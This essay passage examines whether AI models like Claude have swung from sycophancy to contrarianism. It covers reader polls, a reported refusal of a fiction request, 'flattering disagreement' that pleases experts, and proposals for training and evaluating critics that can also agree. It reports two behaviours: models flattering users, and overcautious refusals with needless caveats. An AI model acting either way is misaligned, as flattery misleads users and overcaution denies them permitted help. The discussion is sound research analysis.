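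*I used to love Claude*, a critical column by Grush (2026), included a poll in which 36% of 168 readers said that Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% had noticed no problem. People who open an article with that title are not a random sample. Grush's main example is also a different behavior from objecting to an argument, because Claude refused to help with a story about aliens who cast doubt on religious history. When Grush tried the same prompts in a new conversation, the same model went along without comment. A safety measure could cause such a refusal without affecting how the model responds to arguments.

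*Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?*, by the programmer Cohen, suggests that one possible cause is a badly executed attempt to reduce sycophancy. The research on over-correction makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happened to Claude. Other users have the opposite complaint. Yen, in *Claude Opus 4.7 became me, and I don't like me*, found that the model kept elaborating the argument Yen had just made, and Grush lists it as one of the two models that pushed back least.

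Models can also object so gently that users miss the objection. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), language models often mix affirmation into their corrections of false statements, which makes the corrections harder to notice. A developer who responded to complaints by softening every objection could make this worse.

Researchers could test Horn's complaint directly by mixing claims that are true as stated with claims that need qualification, then counting how often a model adds a caveat to each kind. A model that hedges out of habit would add caveats to both kinds about as often.

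### Disagreement as flattery

In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, the software engineer Goedecke argues that disagreement can be sycophantic. Many experts find open praise distasteful but like to think they welcome criticism. Goedecke thinks the best way to flatter them is to raise an objection they can easily answer by clarifying their idea. Answering it makes them feel both rigorous and right, so it pleases them much more than a truly damaging objection would.

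Goedecke's evidence is personal experience. In one case, a model suggested reordering the three steps of an argument in a draft. When Goedecke showed the reordered draft to a new copy of the model, it sometimes recommended the original order. Flattery could explain this, but a model that has learned to always suggest something would do the same, because at a threshold of 0 any suggestion is better than none.

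Researchers could test the two explanations by varying who the user says wrote the text. If a model is flattering its users, it should raise weaker objections when a user presents a text as her own than when she says a stranger wrote it. If it has only learned to object, authorship should make little difference. Experts could rate the strongest objection in each reply without knowing which prompt produced it.

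Counting objections would miss the problem Goedecke describes. In the case for free buses, a flattering critic might ask whether the author has considered the cost to the city. She can point to her sentence about parking charges and feel that her argument has survived a test, but the critic hasn't told her that the poorest districts have few buses. Rewarding disagreement would not discourage such questions. Rewarding strength would to some extent, because LMCA's rubric would give the question about cost a strength near zero.

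Research on people also gives reason to doubt that disagreement on demand is useful. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated the group's thinking more than any version of the devil's advocate they tried. This finding may not apply to chatbots, since it concerns how people react to one another, and it isn't clear what would count as sincerity in a language model.

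An author can learn more from a critic that sometimes agrees. If a model objects to every text, she can't infer from an objection alone that her argument has a flaw. She has to examine each objection, and after several bad ones she may stop reading them. If a model instead objects to 80% of flawed texts and 20% of sound ones, and half of all texts are flawed, an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 80%.

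### What developers say they want

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks its models to disagree for the sake of it. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, calls for honest opinions even when they are unwelcome. It treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, and also warns against needless caveats and unrequested moralising. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says the assistant should help users without flattering them or always agreeing. It also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model asked for criticism should act as a firm sounding board.

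These aims fit everything the over-correction research recommends, but a written rule affects a model's behaviour only through training and testing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from the Model Spec and teaches models to apply it partly with users' ratings, which tend to reward agreement.

Evaluations can be one-sided too. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, a model that objected to everything could have passed most of the judge's checks for sycophancy. Anthropic would need a second judge that checks for unnecessary objections to find out whether a less sycophantic model had also become more contrarian.

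### Training a critic that can also agree

The most basic safeguard is to train on sound texts as well as flawed ones, preferably in closely matched pairs. A developer could write two versions of the case for free buses, one proposing them everywhere and the other only on routes with spare seats. The warning about full buses is a good objection to the first version and a bad one to the second. A model that raises it both times earns *b* − *c*, while a model that raises it only against the first earns *b*. Matched pairs also keep the model from learning to associate certain subjects or styles with flaws.

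The second is to penalise false objections, but the penalty has to allow for the judge's mistakes. Suppose *b* is 1, *c* is 3, and the judge never accepts a false objection but rejects one true objection in five. The average reward for a true objection is then only 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. The model would learn to withhold many good objections, especially unusual ones that a judge may not recognise. A severe penalty and a mediocre judge could therefore make the model echo arguments again. It would be safer to start with a small penalty and raise it only if experts find that the model objects too often.

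The right threshold also depends on the reader. Someone preparing for a hostile public meeting may want to hear every objection with at least a one-in-five chance of succeeding, while someone deciding whether to publish may want only the serious ones. A model could serve both by stating its confidence in each objection, if developers check whether the stated confidence is accurate.

Developers should report both how often a model accepts valid corrections and how often it resists wrong ones. Suppose model A resists 90% of wrong corrections and accepts 30% of valid ones, while model B resists 80% of wrong corrections and accepts 80% of valid ones. A test of sycophancy alone would favour A, but if half of all corrections are valid, A responds correctly 60% of the time and B 80%. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* likewise argues that evaluations shouldn't target agreement itself, because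 agreeing is often the right response.

For arguments without an answer key, the test can compare how a model responds to insistence without evidence and to relevant evidence, such as a bus timetable. It should also include irrelevant evidence, such as a timetable for a different part of the city, because otherwise a model could pass by giving way to anything that looks like evidence.
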